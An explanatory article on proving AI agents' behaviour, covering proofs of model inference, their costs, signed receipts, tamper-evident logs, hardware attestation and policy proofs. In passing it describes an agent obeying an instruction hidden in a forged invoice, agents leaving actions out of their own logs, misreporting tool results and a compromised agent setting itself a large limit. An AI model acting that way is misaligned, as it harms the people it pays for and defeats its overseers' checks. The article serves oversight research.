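# Per-action and periodic proofs of AI agent behaviour: costs, trade-offs and hybrid designs

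## What is being proved, and when

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks the next step and ordinary software, called the runtime, carries it out. The model only writes text, and the runtime turns parts of that text into tool calls, which are requests to systems such as a bank, a mail server or a database. An action is a step that affects the world outside the model, such as a payment, a message or a changed record. People who depend on an agent mostly cannot watch it work. A customer sees the payment and perhaps a log, and has to take the operator's word that the advertised model chose the payment and that the operator's rules allowed it.

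A cryptographic proof lets the customer or an auditor check a claim of this kind without trusting the operator. A signature certifies only that the sender of a message knew a certain key, as *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) points out. Proving a large model's computation takes far longer than running it, so operators have to choose what to prove, for which actions, and whether an action should wait for its proof.

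### One action, from prompt to effect

A hypothetical service runs an agent that performs 10,000 actions a day, or one every 8.6 seconds if traffic is even. Each action uses 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), including both what the model reads and what it writes, for a total of about 41 million tokens a day. The model has 32 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. The operator keeps them the same all day.

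Suppose a customer of this service asks the agent to pay a supplier's invoice for 480 euros. The runtime builds a prompt from the operator's standing instructions, the customer's request and the text of the invoice. The model reads the prompt and writes its output token by token, including a structured request to pay 480 euros into account 9. Nothing has happened yet outside the model. The runtime checks the request against the operator's policy, which here allows payments that match an invoice and go to an approved account. If the request passes, the runtime calls the bank's payment interface and the bank moves the money. The runtime then logs the bank's response, and the model reports it.

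Each step can leave evidence. Before the day starts, the operator can publish commitments, short values that fix the weights and the policy text so that nobody can swap them later. The runtime can commit to the prompt in the same way as soon as the prompt is complete. Once the output exists, a prover can start on one proof that these weights produced it from this prompt, and another that the payment request satisfies the policy. When the request reaches the tool, the runtime or the bank can sign a receipt, and trusted hardware can attest to the code that ran. The log entry comes last. The value of a piece of evidence depends on which step it comes from and who wrote it. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, observes that an auditor can learn only what an agent was able to do from its settings, and needs a record of the run to learn what it did. Zhao also wants every claim about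 an agent to name the writer of each record behind it, because a bank's log of payments deserves a different kind of trust from the agent's own log.

### The cryptographic parts

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, 32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256. The same data always gives the same hash, changing one character gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash. A hash can therefore serve as a commitment. An operator who publishes the hash of a prompt today can reveal the prompt next month, and anyone can recompute the hash to check that the prompt is the same. If the data is easy to guess, as a payment amount is, the operator hashes it together with a long random number so that an outsider can't find the amount by trying all the likely ones.

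A Merkle root is a single hash that commits to a whole list. Take four log entries A, B, C and D, and write H for the hash function:

```
hA = H(A)    hB = H(B)    hC = H(C)    hD = H(D)
hAB = H(hA, hB)           hCD = H(hC, hD)
root = H(hAB, hCD)
```

To show that C is in the list, the operator gives the checker C, hD and hAB. The checker hashes C, combines the result with hD to get hCD, combines that with hAB, and compares the outcome with the published root. Entries A, B and D stay private, and the path of hashes grows with the logarithm of the list's length. For one day's 10,000 actions, the path is 14 hashes long, or 448 bytes.

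A proof involves a statement, which is the exact claim, a prover who makes the proof and a verifier who checks it. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) describe a prover who rewrites a computation as a large set of equations in a finite number system, such as the whole numbers modulo a prime. The prover then convinces the verifier that they know values for all the intermediate steps (the witness) that satisfy every equation. A succinct proof is short, and checking it takes much less work than repeating the computation; Xia and colleagues put the checking time at milliseconds to seconds.

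A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of its statement. Zero knowledge and succinctness are separate properties, though people often use "ZK" for both. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) gives the example of zk-rollups, which let a blockchain check one short proof instead of many transactions. The transactions are public, so zk-rollups need only succinctness, despite the name. An operator with secret weights also needs zero knowledge. The operator publishes a commitment to the weights, then proves that an output came from the committed weights without revealing them.

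The soundness error is the largest probability that a verifier accepts a false statement. It is slightly above zero because succinct proofs rely on random spot checks of algebra. Suppose a prover claims that two polynomials of degree 1,000 are identical. If they differ, they can agree at no more than 1,000 points. A verifier who compares them at one point, drawn at random from 2⁶⁴ possible points, has less than a one in 10¹⁶ chance of missing the difference. Real proof systems combine many such checks, so the errors add up, and they also depend on assumptions such as the difficulty of finding two inputs with the same hash.

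### Four statements that sound alike

Talk of "verifiable agents" tends to run together four statements:

- This model produced this output.
- This action satisfies this rule.
- This log is complete and unaltered.
- This behaviour was acceptable.

Cryptography can prove the statements about the model and the rule, but only part of the statement about the log. It can prove that behaviour is acceptable only to the extent that someone has defined "acceptable" in a written rule.

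Allen and colleagues write the statement about the model as Output = Program(Input). A proof of it must be tied to the committed weights, the exact prompt and the exact computation, including the random seed if the service picks tokens at random. Such a proof rules out a fraud that is hard to spot from outside, in which a provider advertises a large model but serves a smaller or more coarsely rounded one. It does not show that the output is true. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, calls this a semantic mismatch. A model can compute a confident falsehood without a single arithmetical error, and the proof will still verify. The proof will also verify if the model follows an instruction to pay account 8 hidden in a forged invoice, because the model ran correctly on the prompt it got.

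A proof about the rule catches that payment, and it does so without any reference to the model. Gabbay proposes to write a policy as a logical formula and to translate the formula into arithmetic in which zero means "satisfied" and any positive number means "violated". An equality becomes a squared difference, "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. Let a be the amount of the payment and r the receiving account, and suppose the operator has approved accounts 7 and 9. The policy for the 480-euro invoice is then

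(a − 480)² + (r − 7)² × (r − 9)² = 0.

Paying 480 euros into account 9 gives 0 + 4 × 0 = 0, which passes, while paying the same amount into account 8 gives 0 + 1 × 1 = 1, which fails. In Gabbay's design, the agent attaches a certificate to the proposed action. The certificate identifies the policy and the approved checking key, and contains a succinct proof that the equation holds. The receiving system rejects the action if the proof fails. Gabbay gives no measured proving times and leaves the benchmarks and part of the cryptographic construction to further work.

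The proof need not be cryptographic. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), the agent submits a formal proof with each tool call, written in Lean, a language in which a small program can check every step of a mathematical argument. In the paper's example, a travel agent with a budget of 2,000 euros can make a booking only with a proof that the total, including fees, stays within the budget. Where the verifier has access to the policy and the data, evaluating the rule again may be enough. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) describes a policy check that always gives the same result on the same recorded inputs, so a third party can repeat any decision. Cryptographic proofs become attractive when the data is private or the rule takes a lot of work to evaluate.

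All these methods rely on outside information, such as the text of the invoice or the list of approved accounts. Cryptography can show where information came from more easily than whether it is correct. Allen and colleagues note that a system that fetches data can guarantee that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that it is raining.

It is hard to prove that a log is complete. Many systems chain their log entries by including the previous entry's hash in each new one, so that a change in the middle breaks every later link. Deleting entries from the end breaks no links, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening the work of AI agents in genome design, therefore lets the verifier compare the log with a latest hash and an entry count from outside the log. The paper acknowledges that someone who controls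 both the log and its verifier can still rewrite the chain and recompute all the hashes. Publishing the latest hash elsewhere closes that gap for existing entries, but it doesn't reveal actions that were never logged.

Zhao proves this last point with two imagined histories. In one, an agent sends emails a and b, each with a valid permission. In the other, it also sends email c without permission and leaves it out of its log. The log, its signatures and its hashes are the same in both histories. Any method that reads only this log must return the same verdict in both, so it can never safely confirm that every email had permission. It helps to have a record kept by someone else, such as a mail gateway that every message has to pass through, although a gateway records only what passes through it. Dai and colleagues (2026), whose preprint *Hearsay* Zhao cites, compared the two kinds of record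 using 28 planted omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the log kept by the agent's own software flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. The test was small, but its result agrees with the proof. *Proof of Execution* (2026) makes a similar distinction, counting forged signatures and hash collisions as cryptographic failures but an incomplete trace as a deployment failure.

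Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, starting in December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. But Zhao notes that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a given claim.

Some parts of acceptability translate well into rules, such as a spending limit, a list of recipients or a required approval. Other parts are hard to formalise. Zhao gives the example of a policy that an agent "discloses no identifying information", which depends on what a text means, and adds that no record of an approval shows what the approver understood. Ciliberto and colleagues offer a partial solution. Their travel contract requires hotels with a rating of at least 7 out of 10, and the parties agree at signing on a particular model and prompt whose rating will count as the truth. This makes the clause checkable, but the check confirms only that the agreed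 model rated the hotel at least 7, not that the family will like it. Gabbay calls the difference between a formal rule and what people wanted from it the specification gap, and assigns it to governance rather than to mathematics.

### When to check, and how much

A check can run before an action takes effect, on a schedule, or when somebody disputes the action. A check that runs before a payment is part of the hot path, the work that must finish before the action takes effect, and a failure stops the payment. A scheduled check, such as a nightly one, runs after the money has moved, so a failure can't stop the payment. It can lead to a refund, a correction or a penalty, and perhaps prevent the next bad payment. If checks run only on dispute, the operator proves nothing unless somebody objects within a fixed period, called the challenge window.

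Even if checking happens later, the runtime must commit to the prompt, output and request as they arise. Otherwise, an operator who expects an audit could invent a cleaner history and prove claims about that instead. Hashing a few thousand tokens takes almost no time, so the runtime can make the commitment during the action even when there isn't time to generate a proof.

How many actions to check is a separate choice from when to check them, though discussions often merge the two. Per-action proofs need not be immediate, and periodic proofs can cover every action. The service with 10,000 actions a day could produce a proof for each one overnight, which would give full coverage but would not stop any wrong payments. It could also hold back only payments above 5,000 euros until a proof arrives. That might cover one action in a hundred, but each check could prevent a loss. Batch verification,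 which checks actions in groups after they have taken effect, can also cover either the whole day's actions or a random sample.

What is being proved limits when it can be proved. A rule about one payment can be checked before the payment goes out, because all the information the rule needs is available by then. A claim that a log is complete covers a period of time, so nobody can confirm it until that period ends. A claim about a period can be refuted sooner. On Zhao's analysis, one authentic email without a permission is enough to refute the claim that every email in March had one, provided that the record of permissions is complete for the time when someone could have granted it.

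## What it costs to prove a model's computation for every action

Evaluating the rule for the 480-euro payment takes a handful of multiplications. The model's decision to request the payment takes about 130 trillion, because almost all of its 32 billion weights are used to process each of the 4,096 tokens. A proof that the committed weights produced the request must account for all of that work. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a prover that does this for Qwen2.5-32B, an openly published model of the same size as the one in the example. One proof takes 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor (GPU), about 50 times as long as Solberg's serving software takes to run the same tokens.

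### Exact integers instead of floating point

Language models normally run in floating point, a number format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after every operation. This means the order of operations can change the result. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because each 4 is lost to rounding, while 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. A GPU splits long sums into pieces and adds them in parallel, and the split depends on the software and on how many requests the GPU is handling. The same prompt can therefore give slightly different numbers on different runs. Usually nobody notices, but if two candidates for the next token are almost tied, the difference can change which one is chosen, and every later token is then computed from different text.

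The equations in a proof allow exactly one result, so an honest operator who serves the model in floating point will often be unable to prove its own output. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports a test of this with FlashProve, Anthropic's prototype for proving model replies. Of 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point software, none matched the top choice of the integer version of the model at every position. The mismatches occurred because floating-point and integer computations of the same model gradually diverge, not because anyone had swapped the model.

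The operator therefore has to serve a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. In Solberg's version, the weights are integers from −127 to 127, and the model's definition specifies how to round each result. Integer sums are the same in any order. A verifier can also check each rounding. To prove that 1,003 divided by 16 rounds to 63, the prover shows that 1,003 + 8 − 16 × 63, which equals 3, is between 0 and 15. Only 63 passes this test, since the neighbouring answers, 62 and 64, give 19 and −13.

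All these equations hold modulo a prime, which for Sable is 2,130,706,433. Two numbers that differ by a multiple of the prime count as equal, so a dishonest prover could slip in a wrong value that still satisfies the equation. Solberg prevents this with bounds that keep both sides of every equation below the prime. The small prime justifies this extra work because its numbers fit into a single machine word. Many older systems use numbers of about 256 bits, and as Xia and colleagues point out, a GPU needs several integer operations for each multiplication of that width.

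The integer model is somewhat worse than the original. On WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia text, its top choice for the next token matches the 16-bit original's at 86.3% of positions, against 95.5% for FP8, a common 8-bit floating-point format. The gap is smaller on whole tasks: 88.0% against 88.6% on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, and 81.8% against 83.2% on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU. Solberg estimates that more precise numbers in one part of the attention step would recover about a third of the lost next-token accuracy, but would add 30% to the proving time at 4,096 tokens. The integer model generates text at only 79% of the FP8 speed when the server handles 32 requests together. These losses affect every request, including those that nobody proves, because the operator can't switch to the integer model after answering a request.

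### From intermediate values to a proof

The prover runs the integer model over the whole text and commits to the intermediate values, such as the rounded results of each layer. For 4,096 tokens there are 83 billion of these values, or about 20 million per token. The weights add another 34 billion numbers, which the prover commits to once per model. The prover first doubles the length of each list with an error-correcting code, because a verifier who sampled a few entries from a plain Merkle tree of the original values would probably miss a single false one. After encoding, two lists that differed in one entry differ in at least half of their positions, so a modest number of random samples (153 in Sable) can expose a substitution. Encoding and hashing this much data is a large part of the prover's work.

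Matrix multiplication makes up most of the work of running a model, yet it is the part that proofs handle best. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of products, and a method called sumcheck lets a verifier check such a sum without adding it up. Suppose the prover claims that

1 × 5 + 2 × 6 + 3 × 7 + 4 × 8 = 70.

Number the four positions with two binary digits x and y, as 00, 01, 10 and 11. The two lists of numbers then follow the formulas

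```
a(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y
b(x, y) = 5 + 2x + y
```

and the claim is that a × b, added over the four positions, gives 70. (Any four numbers have such a formula, sometimes with an extra xy term.) The check takes two rounds:

1. The prover adds over y only, leaves x open and sends the result, g(x) = 8x² + 28x + 17. The verifier confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 17 + 53 = 70.
2. The verifier draws a random x, say 3, and computes g(3) = 173. The prover sends h(y) = a(3, y) × b(3, y) = y² + 18y + 77, and the verifier confirms that h(0) + h(1) = 77 + 96 = 173.

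Finally, the verifier draws a random y, say 10, computes h(10) = 357 and checks that it equals a(3, 10) × b(3, 10) = 17 × 21 = 357.

A prover who claimed 71 would have to send a false g in the first round. Different low-degree polynomials rarely agree at a random point, so the verifier's x almost certainly turns the false g into a false claim for the next round, and so on until the last comparison fails. Sable draws its random numbers from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities. The verifier needs only one value from each list, which the prover opens from its commitment. Four terms take two rounds, and a million terms take 20.

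The savings are large for whole matrices. One of the biggest products in a layer of Qwen2.5-32B multiplies a 4,096 × 5,120 matrix by a 5,120 × 27,648 matrix. Computing it takes 580 billion multiplications, while the sumcheck mostly consists of passes over the two matrices' entries, which total about 160 million.

In a real system, the prover derives each random number by hashing everything it has sent so far, a technique known as the Fiat–Shamir transform. The prover can't practically steer these numbers. It also doesn't need to exchange messages with the verifier at every round, so an auditor can check the finished proof months later.

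Sums and products don't cover exponentials, square roots or the other non-linear steps of a model. For these the prover looks up the answer in a public table and proves that every value it used is really there. Suppose the table contains 3, 4 and 5, and the prover looked up 3, 5 and 3 again. Then

1/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 5) + 1/(Z − 3) = 2/(Z − 3) + 0/(Z − 4) + 1/(Z − 5)

holds for every Z at which the fractions exist, and the verifier tests it at a random one. If the prover had used a 6, the left side would contain a fraction that nothing on the right could match. The same kind of lookup shows that a rounding remainder lies between 0 and 15. One 4,096-token proof makes 108 billion lookups into a table of 67 million rows. That number is well above Sable's prime, which creates a loophole: if a prover used the same false value exactly 2,130,706,433 times, its fractions would add up to zero. Solberg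 closes it by splitting the lookups into 103 groups, each too small for the trick.

In the attention step, the model compares each token with itself and every earlier one, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the sequence length. Qwen2.5-32B makes these comparisons 40 times in parallel in each of its 64 layers, which comes to 21 billion comparisons for 4,096 tokens and 344 billion for 16,384. Fast serving software also makes them, but it uses each result immediately and never stores the full set, whereas the prover has to commit to a value and make a lookup for every comparison. These lookups are about a fifth of the total at 4,096 tokens and nearly half at 16,384.

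### Measured proving times

For models of more than ten billion parameters, zkLLM, published by Sun, Li and Zhang in 2024, is the usual starting point. On an A100, an older data-centre GPU, it took 803 seconds to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a Llama model with 13 billion parameters. The proof was smaller than 200 kB and hid the weights. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* cited zkLLM for the claim that proving is thousands of times slower than running a model, which the results of November 2026 have made out of date.

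An agent's customer wants a proof of the whole reply, not just of one pass over a fixed text. Proving each new token separately would mean proving the growing text again for each one. The proofs in *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) cover all the tokens generated for a prompt. Xia and colleagues list its peak speed as 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3 270M, on servers without GPUs. The larger of these models has less than a hundredth as many weights as the model in the example.

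On 2 November 2026, Anthropic published FlashProve, which it built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. It proves the computation behind replies from Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the prover handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU with 24 processor cores. A proof for a 1,024-token request takes up 18.78 MB, and checking it takes 21 seconds on a single processor thread. The prover also takes 39 minutes to commit to the weights, but one commitment serves about 16 million requests. FlashProve hides the weights. Its developers proved the protocol's security properties in Lean, but not those of the fast software that runs it.

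Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens, works only with mixture-of-experts models and does not cover random sampling of tokens. Solberg notes that, by default, each proof checks only the token that should follow the given text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard than requiring each one to be the model's top choice.

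A Sable proof covers every generated token, the point at which the reply stops and any random choices made in sampling. The soundness error is 2⁻¹⁰³. For 4,096 tokens, the proof is 134.8 MiB and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. A 16,384-token sequence takes 397.5 seconds to prove. Proving 4,096 tokens with Qwen3-32B, a newer model of about the same size, takes 121.8 seconds. These times exclude the commitment to the weights and about 24 minutes of software compilation, both of which are done only once. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge.

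| System | Model | Hardware | One proof covers | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13B | A100 GPU | one pass over a text | 2,048 tokens in 803 s |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270M | CPU server | all tokens of a reply | 86 tokens a minute at peak |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400B | H100 GPU | one next token, by default | 24 requests of 1,024 tokens in 223 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32B | RTX PRO 6000 GPU | all tokens of a reply | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 s |

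### Why the overhead ratios are hard to compare

Solberg reports a proving overhead of 41 to 50 times for Sable across the tested lengths and groupings of text, and Help Net Security gives 72 to 94 times for FlashProve. The gap doesn't show that Sable is more efficient, because the two overheads are measured against different baselines. Sable's baseline is Solberg's own integer engine, which takes 1.86 seconds to process the 4,096 tokens. SGLang, a widely used serving program, does the same work in about 1.06 seconds with FP8 numbers, which would put Sable's overhead at about 90 times. FlashProve's baseline is also an FP8 engine, running on eight H100s.

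A slow baseline can make a prover's overhead look low. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, Sable has an overhead of only 17. Solberg attributes this to the integer engine, which generates text for this model unusually slowly, at 201 milliseconds per token. The same proof has an overhead of 41 when compared only with the time taken to read the 4,096-token prompt.

The overhead also depends on the length of the reply, because a model takes much longer to generate a token than to read one in the prompt, while the proving time depends almost entirely on the total length. Solberg's test texts end with only 16 generated tokens. If 512 of the 4,096 tokens were generated, a server with a single user would need about 20 seconds to run the model instead of 1.86, and the overhead would fall below 5. On a busy server that generates 32 replies together, each reply would use only about 2.3 seconds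 of GPU time, and the overhead would be around 40.

Solberg also divides proving time by the number of tokens and the number of parameters that each token uses. This gives 30.2 trillionths of a second for zkLLM, 0.69 for Sable on one 4,096-token text and 0.56 for FlashProve. The calculation removes the serving engine from the comparison, but the hardware, text lengths and claims still differ. Sable's GPU has 3.5 times as many cores as zkLLM's, and zkLLM and FlashProve include zero knowledge, which Sable lacks. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, Sable's figure rises to 6.27, because the work for attention and for committing to all 30 billion weights doesn't shrink when each token uses fewer weights. An operator who wants to know how much compute its proofs will take has to measure GPU seconds per action for its own model and typical prompt.

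### No single cost dominates

Xia and colleagues measured six provers and the seven basic operations behind them, and found that the slowest step depends on the proof system and the length of the input. Faster hardware for any one step would therefore not remove most of the overhead in every case. In their tests of fine-tuning, where a small add-on to a fixed model is trained, opening the commitments to the fixed weights took nearly as long for 64 tokens as for 2,048, while the work on intermediate values grew with the length. Handling the weights faster would therefore help most with short inputs, while long inputs would benefit more from speeding up everything else.

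A GPU may have too little memory to generate a proof at all, regardless of its speed. One configuration with a 13-billion-parameter model failed on a GPU with 40 GB of memory but finished on one with 80 GB. Sable would need several terabytes to hold all the intermediate values of a 16,384-token proof, so it keeps only the values at the boundaries between layers and recomputes the rest as needed. This takes longer but lets the proof fit on one GPU.

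Solberg's breakdown of Sable is consistent with this. In the main proving phase for one layer, an earlier version of the prover spent about 13% of its time on the softmax lookups of attention at 4,096 tokens and 30% at 16,384. (Softmax turns comparison scores into weights that add up to one.) One of the biggest gains came from outside the cryptography. Replaying a recorded sequence of GPU commands, so that the main processor didn't have to reissue them for each layer, cut the time for a 4,096-token proof from 133 to 106 seconds, though it saved about 1% at 16,384 tokens. A chip that made one cryptographic operation ten times faster would leave most of the other work unchanged.

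### The bill for 10,000 actions

Solberg uses a public rental price of 2.50 dollars per GPU-hour. At that price the example service would pay the following to prove each of its actions separately:

| | Running the model | Proving it |
|---|---|---|
| GPU time per action | 1.86 s | 92.5 s |
| Cost per action | 0.13 cents | 6.4 cents |
| GPUs busy all day | 0.22 | 10.7 |
| Cost per day | about 13 dollars | about 640 dollars |

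The figures assume even traffic and GPUs that are never idle. Over a year, the proofs would cost about 234,000 dollars, compared with 4,700 for running the model. Whether that is too much depends on the value of the actions. For a 480-euro payment, 6.4 cents is a small addition and less than many payment fees. For an agent that updates database records all day, the proofs could easily cost more than the work is worth. Proving several actions together lowers the price per action, because the proofs share some of the work.

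For the payment, the delay is a bigger problem than the price. If the bank waited for the proof, the customer would wait 92.5 seconds for the prover and 19 for the verifier, plus the time to transfer the file, after a decision that took the model about two seconds. Renting more GPUs would let the service work on more proofs at the same time, but it would not shorten this wait, because each of Sable's proofs runs on a single GPU. FlashProve's speed of 110 tokens per second is also a measure of throughput. Anthropic measured it on batches of 24 requests, with each batch taking 223 seconds, so it does not mean that a 1,024-token request takes about nine seconds.

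Eleven GPUs would barely keep up with one action every 8.6 seconds, so any busy hour would create a backlog. If all the actions fell within an eight-hour working day, the service would need 33 GPUs to finish the proofs in those eight hours. If the proofs could continue overnight, 11 would be enough.

Each of those GPUs uses about 37 GiB of its own memory for a 4,096-token proof, and the host machine needs another 101 GiB. At 16,384 tokens, the figures rise to 72 and 175 GiB. A 32,768-token proof does not fit on Solberg's 96 GB GPU. This limit matters for agents because each tool result lengthens their prompts, so an operator might have to shorten an agent's working history to keep its actions provable.

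The proofs are also large, totalling 1.4 TB a day. Checking them all would keep slightly more than two processor cores busy around the clock. An auditor could easily manage that, but a customer probably wouldn't want to download 134.8 MiB to confirm one payment. Solberg plans to shrink the proofs by using a second, much shorter proof that the verifier accepts the first, but has built only some of the parts. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) addresses the same problem and replaces a component that took up 149.8 MB by itself.

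Sable is not zero-knowledge, which restricts who can use it. The verifier needs the full text that the model read, so the operator would have to show its standing instructions to anyone who checks the payment. The proofs also gradually reveal the weights, since each one opens the weight commitment at new random positions. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs are enough to reconstruct every weight. This is harmless for an open model such as Qwen2.5-32B. If the service in the example used a secret model, anyone who collected all its proofs would have the weights before the end of the second day. FlashProve avoids this leak, but its limit of 1,024 tokens is a quarter of what each action in the example uses.

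## Cheaper checks that fit before each action

Most of that computation comes from the choice of what to prove. If a customer only needs to know that a payment stayed under a limit, the prover can ignore the model's weights and all 4,096 tokens and work with a single number. Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, measured 6.2 milliseconds for a proof that a hidden 32-bit number lies in a given range, on one processor core of a virtual server. A spending limit takes two such proofs, or about 12 milliseconds. Solberg's proof of the model's computation takes about 7,500 times as long and needs a high-end GPU.

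Several other checks are fast enough to run before each action. The simplest require trust in software that the operator runs, while stronger ones replace some of that trust with hardware or mathematics.

### Receipts and signed logs

In NabaOS, Basu's proposed system, the runtime writes a receipt for every tool call with the tool's name, the time, hashes of the input and output, and a few facts from the output, such as the number of results. The runtime then uses a secret key to compute a short code, called an HMAC, over the receipt. The model has no access to the key, so it can't make a valid receipt for a call that didn't happen. If the model reports five emails and the receipt records three, the software detects the mismatch.

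Comparing a response with its receipts took 12 milliseconds. Basu tested the method on 1,800 scripted responses, 1,200 of which contained planted errors, and reports that it caught 91% of the errors and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean responses. The six types of error were equally common, but their detection rates average 87%, so the 91% figure may be slightly too high. Basu acknowledges that real agents' errors may be subtler than planted ones.

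A payment's receipt exists only after the payment has happened, so receipts from earlier steps are more useful for stopping a bad payment. Before paying the 480-euro invoice, the runtime can use them to check that the agent opened the invoice and looked up account 9, and that the amount matches the one the invoice tool returned. NabaOS can be set to block any response that contradicts its receipts.

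All of this relies on the runtime, which holds the key. Anyone who can check an HMAC can also make one, because both require the same key, so receipts for outside customers would need public-key signatures. Basu's printed formula leaves the number of results out of the signed fields, although the text includes it. Even a perfect receipt shows only what the tool returned. Of the claims in responses that NabaOS rated "fully verified", 1.3% were wrong, mostly because the tool had supplied bad data.

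*Proof of Execution* describes a system that logs each action before carrying it out. A gateway checks each request against the agent's permissions and signs its decision. The component that carries out the action must then send an entry to a recorder and wait for the recorder to sign it and add it to a hash chain. If only this component holds the bank credentials, no payment can go out without a log entry.

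In a prototype on one machine, checking and logging added about 2.7 milliseconds to each run of an agent: 1.1 for the gateway's decision, 0.8 for the recorder and the rest for preparing the entries. A run with a single action went from 4.1 to 6.8 milliseconds. The permission rules were fairly simple, and more complicated ones would take longer. At 10,000 runs a day, a month of compressed logs takes up only about 330 MB, although keeping the documents and tool responses needed to replay each run could multiply that by 10 to 100.

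The prototype rejected every altered log and every attempt to bypass the gateway, in 10,000 trials of each. None of the simulated attackers had stolen a signing key, so the test shows that the mechanism works but not that the keys are safe. The log also doesn't show whether the permissions were sensible, because the system will produce a valid record of any harmful payment they allow.

Permissions can also become outdated when an agent gains new tools. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, gives the example of an agent certified to write and test code that later adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Its credentials usually remain valid even though its abilities have changed. Zhou proposes a certificate that identifies the agent's model and includes a hash of its tool list. Before granting access, the verifier hashes the current tool list and compares the result with the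 hash in the certificate. Verification takes 97 microseconds, or 13.8 milliseconds for a version that uses zero-knowledge proofs to keep details private. For closed-source tools, the hash covers only the public description, such as the name, version and interface, so the tool's code could change unnoticed.

### Hardware attestation

Whoever controls the runtime can forge its receipts, so the verifier has to trust them. Attestation shifts this trust to the chip's manufacturer. A processor with a protected area, called an enclave, hashes the program loaded there and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved program. The program runs directly, so there is no proving overhead. Some data-centre GPUs have a similar protected mode, so attestation can cover the language model as well as the code around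 it. Encrypting the data that moves between the GPU and the main processor adds some delay, depending on the workload.

Gopalakrishna combines attestation with proofs of rules, but has tested the combination only with a simulated signing authority, so there are no timings for real hardware. The paper lists several overheads that remain to be measured. The verifier has to check the manufacturer's certificates, the message grows from 608 bytes to several kilobytes, and someone has to approve a new hash each time the program is rebuilt. Some of this work can be done in advance, as in the design by Ciliberto and colleagues, where both parties attest the enforcement software once, before they sign a contract, instead of before every action.

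If an attestation and a proof are merely sent together, an operator could attach a genuine attestation to a proof that came from a different program. To prevent this, the enclave in Gopalakrishna's design adds to the attestation a hash of the hidden value's commitment, the rule and the action. The prover also includes a hash of the attestation in the data from which it derives the proof's random numbers. Replacing either the attestation or the proof makes verification fail.

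Attestation shows which program ran, but the program may contain mistakes or receive false data. Zhou adds that an attested agent can still quietly acquire new tools, and that nobody can audit an attested system that keeps no reliable records.

### Proofs that an action satisfies a rule

A predicate is a condition that is either true or false, such as "the amount is at most 500 euros". Gopalakrishna's system lets one agent prove a predicate to another without revealing the amount. It hides the amount v in a commitment

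C = v·G + r·H,

where G and H are fixed public points on an elliptic curve and r is a random number. C reveals nothing about v, but the verifier can still calculate with it. For a public limit L, the verifier computes

L·G − C = (L − v)·G − r·H,

which is a commitment to the amount left under the limit. The prover then shows that both v and L − v lie between 0 and 2³² − 1. With a limit of 500 and a payment of 480, the remainder is 20, which passes. A payment of 600 leaves −100. The curve's arithmetic has no negative numbers, so −100 wraps around to a number far above 2³², and the range proof fails. The range proof for v is needed because a "payment" of −100 would leave 600, which would otherwise pass.

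A number is in this range if it can be written with 32 binary digits. The simpler of Gopalakrishna's two provers commits to every digit and proves that each one is 0 or 1, which takes 749 milliseconds and produces a 28.3 KB proof. The other uses Bulletproofs, a method that compresses these checks into a 608-byte proof that takes 6.2 milliseconds to make and 1.0 to verify. A complete limit check needs two range proofs, but the paper's estimate of about 7 milliseconds seems to count only one, so 14 is more realistic. That still fits the 10 to 50 milliseconds that Gopalakrishna allows for a check within a tool call.

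The mathematics holds even if the agent is malicious, but someone trustworthy has to set the limit. If agents could register their own rules, a compromised agent could set itself an enormous limit and comply with it. The gateway therefore accepts only rules signed by a governance team. It also ties each proof to one order, a rule version and a one-time number, so an agent can't reuse an old proof for a new payment.

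ERC-8354, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, hides the rule instead of the payment. The draft compares this to a company's expense cards. The card network doesn't publish its fraud rules, because fraudsters would use them as a guide. Under the standard, an operator publishes only a hash of its rules. When an agent proposes an action, the operator's policy engine evaluates the rules and proves that the result was "allow". A program on the blockchain, called a guard contract, then decides whether the action can go ahead:

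1. The guard computes a hash of the action it is about to carry out, including the recipient, the amount and a counter, and compares it with the hash in the proof.
2. It checks that the permission has not expired, that nobody has used it before and that the rules behind it are still acceptable.
3. It verifies the proof. If this or any earlier check fails, the whole transaction is cancelled.

The proof covers a fixed program that reads the rules as data, so an operator can change its rules every week without installing a new verifier on every blockchain. This proof takes longer to generate than one built for a single rule, but the draft gives no proving times.

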